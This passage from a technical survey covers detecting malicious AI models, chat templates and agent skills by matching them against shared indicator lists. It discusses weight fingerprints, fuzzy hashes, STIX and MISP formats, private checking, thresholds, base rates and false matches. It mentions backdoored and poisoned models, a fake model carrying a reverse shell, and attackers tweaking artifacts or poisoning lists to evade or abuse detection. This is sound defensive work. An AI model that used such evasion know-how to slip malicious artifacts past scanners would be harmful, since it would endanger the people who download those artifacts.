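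| Structure, such as format and tensor shapes | Comparisons that the shapes make impossible, such as a cosine between tensors of different sizes | Models that someone may have pruned, expanded or converted |
| Digest, such as a fuzzy hash or SimHash | Pairs that score worse than every kind of variant the defender wants to find, as measured in tests | Large model files with an ssdeep score of 0 |
| Weight comparison | Shared lineage, if the aligned weights are uncorrelated | Students made by distillation, and models whose harm is in code or templates |

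The stages should run separately for each part of an artifact, so that a match with harmless weights doesn't clear a file whose chat template is poisoned. Scripts and templates are small enough for a defender to compare all of them, so they don't need the filters designed for weights.

Filtering by tensor shape saves the most time in a lineage search. If 100,000 of the repositories had the right shapes, fingerprinting them would take 139 days on one machine, and much less on several. A hosting site could avoid this search-time work by fingerprinting each model when it is uploaded. The fingerprints for 2.75 million models would take up about 4 TB, but a 256-bit SimHash of each would take up only 88 MB. A tool could search the SimHashes first, then fetch the full fingerprints of the best candidates.

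After a match in the last row, the defender still has to compare deltas or try the known trigger.

### STIX and MISP

Defenders can use each other's indicators only if their tools agree on how to write them down. The main standard is STIX 2.1, from the industry consortium OASIS. The text that OASIS (2025) published in April 2025 names eight types of hash:

- MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256, SHA-512, SHA3-256 and SHA3-512, which are exact
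- ssdeep and TLSH, which are fuzzy

The list has no entry for sdhash, LZJD, perceptual hashes or weight fingerprints. The accompanying list of corrections, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), added Rust to the programming languages that malware may use, but no new hash. TLSH is a precedent for adding one. In August 2019, someone at Trend Micro, which developed TLSH, wrote to the committee about including it, according to an OASIS mailing-list archive (2019).

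Defenders can share other types of hash without waiting for the committee, because the hash list is an open vocabulary that allows other values. STIX also lets organisations define extensions with new properties or new kinds of object. Two organisations could agree on an "AI model" object that holds tensor hashes, a chat template and a weight fingerprint. Anyone who hadn't adopted the extension would receive the data but couldn't use it.

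MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, has a longer list of types. A table from CIRCL (2025), the Luxembourg response centre that helps develop MISP, includes ssdeep, TLSH, telfhash (for Linux programs) and vhash (VirusTotal's own similarity hash). MISP doesn't appear to have a type for weight fingerprints either. Users can group fields into new objects, but each field must use an existing type, so a fingerprint would have to go in a general field such as "text", which MISP could store but not compare.

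A similarity hash is an incomplete indicator on its own, even when the sharing format has a field for it. STIX's pattern language can check whether a file's TLSH hash equals a given value, but not whether the distance between two hashes is below a threshold such as 30, so the recipient's own software has to make that comparison. The sender should state the threshold, whether the hash covers the whole file or only an extracted payload, and how many harmless files it matched in tests.

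A recipient can compare a weight fingerprint only with fingerprints made in the same way, so a useful record would include the tool and its version, the base model, the tensor shapes and the number format.

### Checking a file against a private list

Some organisations won't publish their indicators, because attackers could use them to test new variants in advance. Their clients may not want to reveal a private model or script, and even a fuzzy hash of it gives away information about its contents. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) describes a way to check whether a file resembles anything on a secret list without either side seeing the other's data.

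The sender of a file and the server that owns the list first compute the file's fuzzy hash together using a *garbled circuit*, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties run a calculation without revealing their inputs to each other. They then privately compare the hash with every entry on the list. If no entry is close enough, the server stores a token for the file. Before opening the file, the recipient runs a much faster check that it still has a valid token. The server deletes all tokens when it updates the list, so an earlier approval doesn't let through a file that matches a new entry.

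| Party | If the file passes | If the file matches an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Only that it passed | Only that it failed |
| Server | Nothing about the file's contents | Which entries it is close to, and so roughly what its hash is |
| Recipient | That this exact file passed | That it has no valid token |

The server also sees who sent the file to whom. The protocol assumes that the server follows the rules, though it may try to learn from the data it handles. The server must also limit the number of checks, since a client with unlimited attempts might work out what is on the list.

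The full check is slow. These are the times in seconds with TLSH, which was the fastest of the three fuzzy hashes that the researchers tried:

| File size | 100 entries | 1,000 entries | 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kB | 14 | 83 | 781 |
| 200 kB | 208 | 283 | 978 |
| 1 MB | 1,013 | 1,078 | 1,773 |

Computing the hash alone required sending 60 MB of data for the 5 kB file. The recipient's check uses far fewer resources, taking 0.19 seconds and 7.2 kB for a 100 kB file, regardless of the length of the list. One entry can stand for a cluster of similar malicious files, so 10,000 entries may cover many more than 10,000 files.

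The time grows by about 0.08 seconds for each entry, so a list of 5.4 million entries would take nearly five days to check. The server can't avoid this by using an index like banding, because looking in only some of the buckets would reveal something about the file. Exact matching is much easier to do privately. For a 100 kB file, an existing protocol compared exact values with the full list, without clustering, in 61 seconds, using 630 MB of data.

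File size matters even more for AI. The largest file tested was 1 MB, and the time grows by about one second per kilobyte. At that rate, a 15 GB model would take almost six months. A chat template, a script or a payload extracted from a pickle is small enough for the method to be practical with a short list. For weights, the two sides could in principle skip the joint hashing and compare only short SimHash codes, since the private comparison works on Hamming distances. The server would then have to trust the client to compute the code honestly. That is reasonable when a company is checking a model it has downloaded for its own use, but not when an uploader wants a model approved.

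## False matches, missed variants and the choice of threshold

A defender who uses a similarity measure to check artifacts against a list of indicators has to choose a threshold for how similar an artifact must be to count as a match. A looser threshold finds more variants but also produces more false matches.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, measured this trade-off on live data. Their tool is a classifier for malicious Python packages, not a similarity measure, but it also gives each package a score, so a threshold works the same way. They ran it on about 91,800 packages released on PyPI over 37 days, of which 216 were malicious:

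| Maximum false positive rate | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.75% | 70.1% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% | 99.8% |

Moving from the 1% row to the 0.1% row removes 700 false matches but loses 88 malicious packages.

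Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is almost useless here because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.76% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in the 1% row.

Tests with equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples are also misleading because they overstate precision for sites where most artifacts are harmless. Suppose a measure detects 95% of malicious artifacts and flags 1% of harmless ones. On 100 of each, it makes 95 correct matches and one false match, a precision of 99%. At the same threshold, its precision would be below 1% on a site where malicious artifacts are rare enough.

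### Base rates

The reason is Bayes' rule. Let π be the *prevalence*, the share of artifacts that are malicious, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. A share πt of all artifacts is malicious and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged, so

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Assume that 1 artifact in 10,000 is malicious. A million artifacts then include 100 malicious ones, and a measure with 95% detection finds 95 of them:

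| False positive rate | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Detecting more of the malicious artifacts hardly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 1%, finding all 100 instead of 95 would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that security researchers still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that these are also misleading if the test set contains an unrealistic share of malicious samples.

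The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption that can be checked against several scans. All 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan came from Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the 145,000 models scanned. For agent skills, *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious ones in seven registries, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157. The team behind the second paper collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that looked suspicious, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

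| Collection | Size | Confirmed malicious | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models, Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study | 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Hugging Face models, March–May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Agent skills, the 98,380 | 98,380 | 157 | 1 in 630 |
| PyPI releases over 37 days | 91,824 | 216 | 1 in 430 |
| Agent skills, seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 1 in 380 |

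The true rates are probably higher, because each study counts only what its tools and reviewers found. So 1 in 10,000 is somewhat pessimistic for models and very pessimistic for skills. With 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate, precision would be 3.6% at a rate of 1 in 2,600 and 20% at 1 in 380. *MalSkills* achieved a higher precision of 65%, because the 220 harmless skills it flagged were only 0.15% of those it scanned.

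Even a very good scanner would flag mostly harmless models on Hugging Face, where 1 model in 2,600 is malicious. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle scanner that found all 92 malicious models in its benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, so about 93% of the models it flagged were malicious. With the same error rates at the prevalence on Hugging Face, that share would fall to about 5%. The real figure would probably be higher, since the scanner reads only pickle-based files and most malicious models are in such formats.

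### Longer lists of indicators

The false positive rate of a search also depends on the number of indicators. Suppose a harmless artifact has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one indicator. If the knowledge base holds N independent indicators, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

If each comparison independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a harmless item has a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of 100 indicators, and a 9.5% chance with 10,000 indicators. A threshold that worked well on a short list can therefore become unusable as the list grows, even though the measure is the same.

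The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall false-match rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall rate at 0.1% with 10,000 indicators, the defender needs a threshold that gives each comparison a 1 in 10 million chance of a false match.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a refined version of this to test whether one model was derived from another. They give the model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They also compare the model with several unrelated "control" models, because even unrelated models often agree. A statistical test then gives a *p-value* for each control, which is the chance of seeing at least this large a difference in agreement if the suspected parent were no closer to the model than that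 control.

The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts these p-values. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest must be at most 5%/10, the next at most 5%/9, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The test reports a match only if all ten pass. Testing many possible parents separately would require a further correction. Nikolić and colleagues instead pick the most similar model and test whether it is significantly closer than all the others. On more than 600 models, their method had a precision of 90–95% and found 80–90% of the derived models.

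The choice of controls matters as much as the calculation. If a defender uses general-purpose models as controls when testing a coding model, any other coding model will look unusually similar to it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) computes exact p-values from model weights, under certain assumptions about how developers trained the models. Its test correctly identified every related pair among 210. A defender can adjust these p-values directly for the length of the list, but the test detects only lineage, so a harmless relative of a malicious model would still be a false match.

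The 9.5% figure depends on the indicators being independent, but many are near-copies of one another. Montaruli and colleagues grouped 87 of the malicious packages they found into 22 campaigns, with almost identical code within each campaign. Most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected came from two accounts.

As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 indicators form 100 groups of 100, and all the indicators in a group match the same artifacts. There are effectively 100 independent chances of a false match, so the chance that a harmless artifact matches at least one indicator falls from 9.5% to 0.1%. The average number of false matches per harmless artifact is still 0.1, because each artifact that falsely matches one indicator also matches the other 99 in its group. An analyst could easily mistake 100 matches for overwhelming evidence when they all come from one coincidence.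 It is better to count the campaigns that an artifact matches than the indicators.

### What a test with no errors proves

Bin Adil and Aamir's test of modelDNA, with no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, sounds reassuring, but the true rate could still be quite high. If the false-match rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

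(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p. This result, the *rule of three*, means that zero errors in n trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 3/n.

For 107 trials, the limit is 2.8%. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of Hugging Face repositories at 2.9 million, so a rate of 2.8% would mean about 81,000 false matches if each repository were compared only once. Their tool compares each model with 37 reference models. The 107 pairs are also weaker evidence than 107 independent trials because they reuse the same small set of models.

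A defender would need 300,000 trials without an error to support a false positive rate of 0.001%. That is feasible for hashes of scripts or images, but not for a method whose results someone has to check by hand.

The same rule applies to missed variants. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from those their scanner had judged harmless, and reviewers read every file in each. The reviewers found no threats, which by this rule means that at most 2.1% of the skills judged harmless are malicious. The scanner had judged about 6,000 skills harmless, so it could still have missed up to about 125 malicious ones.

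A scan that finds nothing can also put an upper limit on prevalence. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on the platform ModelScope, so up to 1 in 10,000 there could be malicious in ways their tool detects, and more could be malicious in ways it misses.

### Setting the threshold

A defender should test the measure on harmless artifacts first, since they will make up nearly everything it is applied to. Randomly chosen ones are too easy to tell from malicious ones, so the test set needs hard negatives, such as the clean original of an infected model, separately trained models with the same architecture, or harmless skills that do the same job as a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, included three groups of Qwen models with similar designs and training but different origins.

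The defender should then decide what rate of false matches is acceptable, find the threshold that gives that rate, and measure how many malicious variants it still detects. The defender should choose the threshold on one set of artifacts and measure the results on another. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) found that earlier malware studies had commonly used the test set for both, or didn't explain what they had done. Choosing the threshold on the test set assumes that the defender already knows the right threshold for unseen files, and it often gave the wrong detection rate.

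Tools can also rank differently by detection rate at a fixed false positive rate than by AUC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method of Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of 0.988 and Stemma had 0.965. But at a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma found 89.8% of the related pairs, and the best of the other methods found 81.6%. The test can't support claims about much lower false positive rates, because it had only 672 unrelated pairs, and 1% of those is about seven.

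Some tools turn the score into a probability. The probability is *calibrated* if 90% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 are matches, and likewise for other values. But calibration holds only for the prevalence in the data that the tool was trained on. Suppose half of that data was malicious. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the evidence multiplied them by 9. On a site where 1 artifact in 10,000 is malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%.

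Bin Adil and Aamir advise readers to trust modelDNA's rankings and verdicts more than its exact probabilities. They fitted the probabilities to artificial models, and 13 real related pairs are too few to check them.

Two thresholds are usually better than one. The defender blocks artifacts that score above the upper threshold, sends those between the two to a reviewer and lets the rest through. Pandey and colleagues label skills "malicious" at a score of 0.70 or more and "suspicious" from 0.50 up to that. The gap between the thresholds has to be narrow enough for reviewers to keep up.

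Reviewers vary widely in how many alerts they can handle. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and gave it up two years later because of the false positives. Its maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) reports that the maintainers wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001% for alerts they would review, and an even lower rate for automatic blocking.

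Montaruli and colleagues missed that target by a wide margin, but at the 0.1% setting their tool produced only 2.2 false matches a day, alongside 2.5 correct ones. At a minute each, checking the false matches fits within the maintainers' 20 minutes a week. They also tried the tool on 584 packages that a large software company uses. With so few packages to watch, the company could use the 10% setting, which produced 46 false alerts in 37 days.

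A threshold also needs retesting as the population changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate of Montaruli and colleagues' tool fell from about 95% on their test set to 69% on newly released packages. Populations can change quickly. Xiong and Zhang (2026) report in *After the Party* that the skills marketplace ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Skills with more downloads were less likely to stay listed in March but more likely to by June. They recommend keeping a version history of every threshold and retesting each threshold after any large shift.

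A new model family can make an old threshold unreliable, because its members may resemble one another, or an older family, more closely than any pair in the original test set. Before relying on that threshold, the defender should add the new base model and some of its harmless derivatives to the test set.

### Combining two measures

A defender with two measures can require both to match or accept a match from either. Suppose each finds 90% of variants and flags 1% of harmless artifacts, and their errors are independent:

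| Rule | Variants found | Harmless artifacts flagged | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Both must match | 81% | 0.01% | 45% |
| Either may match | 99% | 1.99% | 0.5% |

Nearly all of the benefit of requiring both measures to match depends on their false positives being independent. If the second measure also wrongly flags half of the harmless artifacts that the first wrongly flags, the combined false positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and precision falls from 45% to 1.6%.

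Two tools often make the same errors because they react to the same feature. In Ali and Case's rerun of the pickle scanners, ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 of 252 harmless models, so requiring both scanners to agree would not have removed any false matches. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about one false match in common.

Qin and colleagues found the same problem on Hugging Face. They inspected 21 popular models that the site had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. ModelScan flagged all 21 too, but none of the roughly 480 other harmless models that it could read. Most of the 21 were versions of the image-recognition model YOLO, which use the function getattr. The site's label and ModelScan's verdict are largely not independent evidence, because both treat getattr as suspicious.

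Accepting a match from either tool can still miss variants, because both tools may miss the same ones. ClawHub runs three scanners on its skills, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) stresses that they examine different things. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with two human reviewers on a sample from a pool of 276 skills. The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved a closer look, which is a broader category than malicious skills.

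The best single scanner, which uses a language model, found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. Xiong and Zhang's figures imply that accepting a flag from any of the three scanners raised the detection rate to only about 65% and the false positive rate to about 31%. If the scanners' misses had been independent, the detection rate would have been 77%. The two extra scanners added roughly 5 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. The sample is small, so these numbers are approximate.

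Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanners covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 (39%) and all three flagged 446 (0.7%). Neither set would make a sensible block list. Xiong and Zhang warn that scanners that flag different skills don't necessarily complement each other, because they may be making different mistakes.

The same caution applies to adding up scores from several measures, as Krawczyk and colleagues propose. If a shared tokenizer affects two of the measures, the total counts it twice. A second measure is useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. For a suspected backdoor, testing the model with the recorded trigger adds far more to a weight comparison than a second weight comparison would.

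### The cost of each error

The right threshold also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that failing to act against a malicious artifact costs M and acting against a harmless one costs F. If the probability that the artifact is malicious is p, acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Here is an example with invented costs, where M is 1,000:

| Action | Cost if the artifact is harmless | Act if the probability is above |
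|---|---|---|
| Ask an analyst to look | 1 | 0.1% |
| Block the artifact | 100 | 9% |
| Accuse the publisher in public | 20,000 | 95% |

The threshold for an accusation should be even higher in practice, because blocking the artifact already protects users and an accusation adds little protection.

These probabilities depend on the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 items is malicious, an item matched by the measure with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate has a 0.9% chance of being malicious. By this table, that chance justifies having an analyst review the item but not blocking it.

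People who run such systems disagree about whether false positives or missed detections are worse. PyPI's maintainers tolerate missing some malicious packages, partly because many such packages have hardly any downloads. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on malicious commands in company networks, argues that it is better to have analysts sift through extra false positives than to miss an attack.

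Relying on analysts to check matches works only while they keep checking them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that some detection systems for Python packages produce over 4,000 false alerts a week, and that organisations respond by switching the tools off or loosening their settings. Too many false matches can therefore lead to more missed attacks.

The fake Qwen2 model with its reverse shell shows that a missed variant can do serious damage even with few downloads. A false match can damage a publisher's reputation and drive away their users, or lead a company to retrain a model unnecessarily. For lineage claims, Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection. Their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model, and it shows how similar unrelated models are. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody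 should use their method as the only basis for enforcement.

An accused publisher also needs a way to check the evidence. During the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, the accusers' analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. Bin Adil and Aamir published their tool, data and fingerprints partly for this reason.

### Errors in the knowledge base

No threshold can prevent false matches to an indicator that was listed by mistake. If somebody records the hash of a harmless file as malicious, every copy of that file will match perfectly. Such mistakes occur even in small, carefully built collections. Ali and Case found that one of the 84 models labelled malicious in Kellas and colleagues' test set contained no payload.

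People can also cause false matches on purpose. They may alter a harmless artifact so that it resembles a listed one, which is easier against loose similarity measures than against exact hashes. They may also get harmless material onto the list, for instance by reporting a competitor's model, and shared lists are more vulnerable to this than private ones. Their aim may be to have the competitor blocked, or to send analysts so many false alerts that they stop trusting the tool.

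The first remedy is to review indicators before listing them, which should also catch those that cover shared components instead of the payload. Review is worthwhile even when an expert has reported the threat. When Pandey and colleagues had a lead reviewer check reported threats against the files, two plausible ones turned out to be wrong, including a "device fingerprint" that was only a random number.

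Their scanner raises a skill's severity automatically, unless the increase rests solely on a pattern known to cause false positives, but lowers it only after a human agrees. This is sensible for a scanner because a wrong downgrade can hide a real attack, but in a shared knowledge base the same rule would make false entries easy to add and hard to remove.

Expiry dates help with indicators that go stale, such as IP addresses. The exact hash of a malicious file stays valid indefinitely. A fuzzy hash or weight fingerprint also keeps matching the malicious artifact, but it may match new harmless artifacts too, so the defender should retest it periodically instead of deleting it on a fixed date.

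Finally, publishers need a way to appeal to a person who can inspect the artifact and correct the list. To argue their case well, they need to know which indicator matched and at what score. This conflicts with keeping the list secret, since the same details would help an attacker adjust the next variant. A fully private check doesn't reveal these details, so the owner of the list has to review the match on the publisher's behalf. If an appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach everyone who received the indicator, or the artifact will stay blocked wherever an old copy of the list is used.
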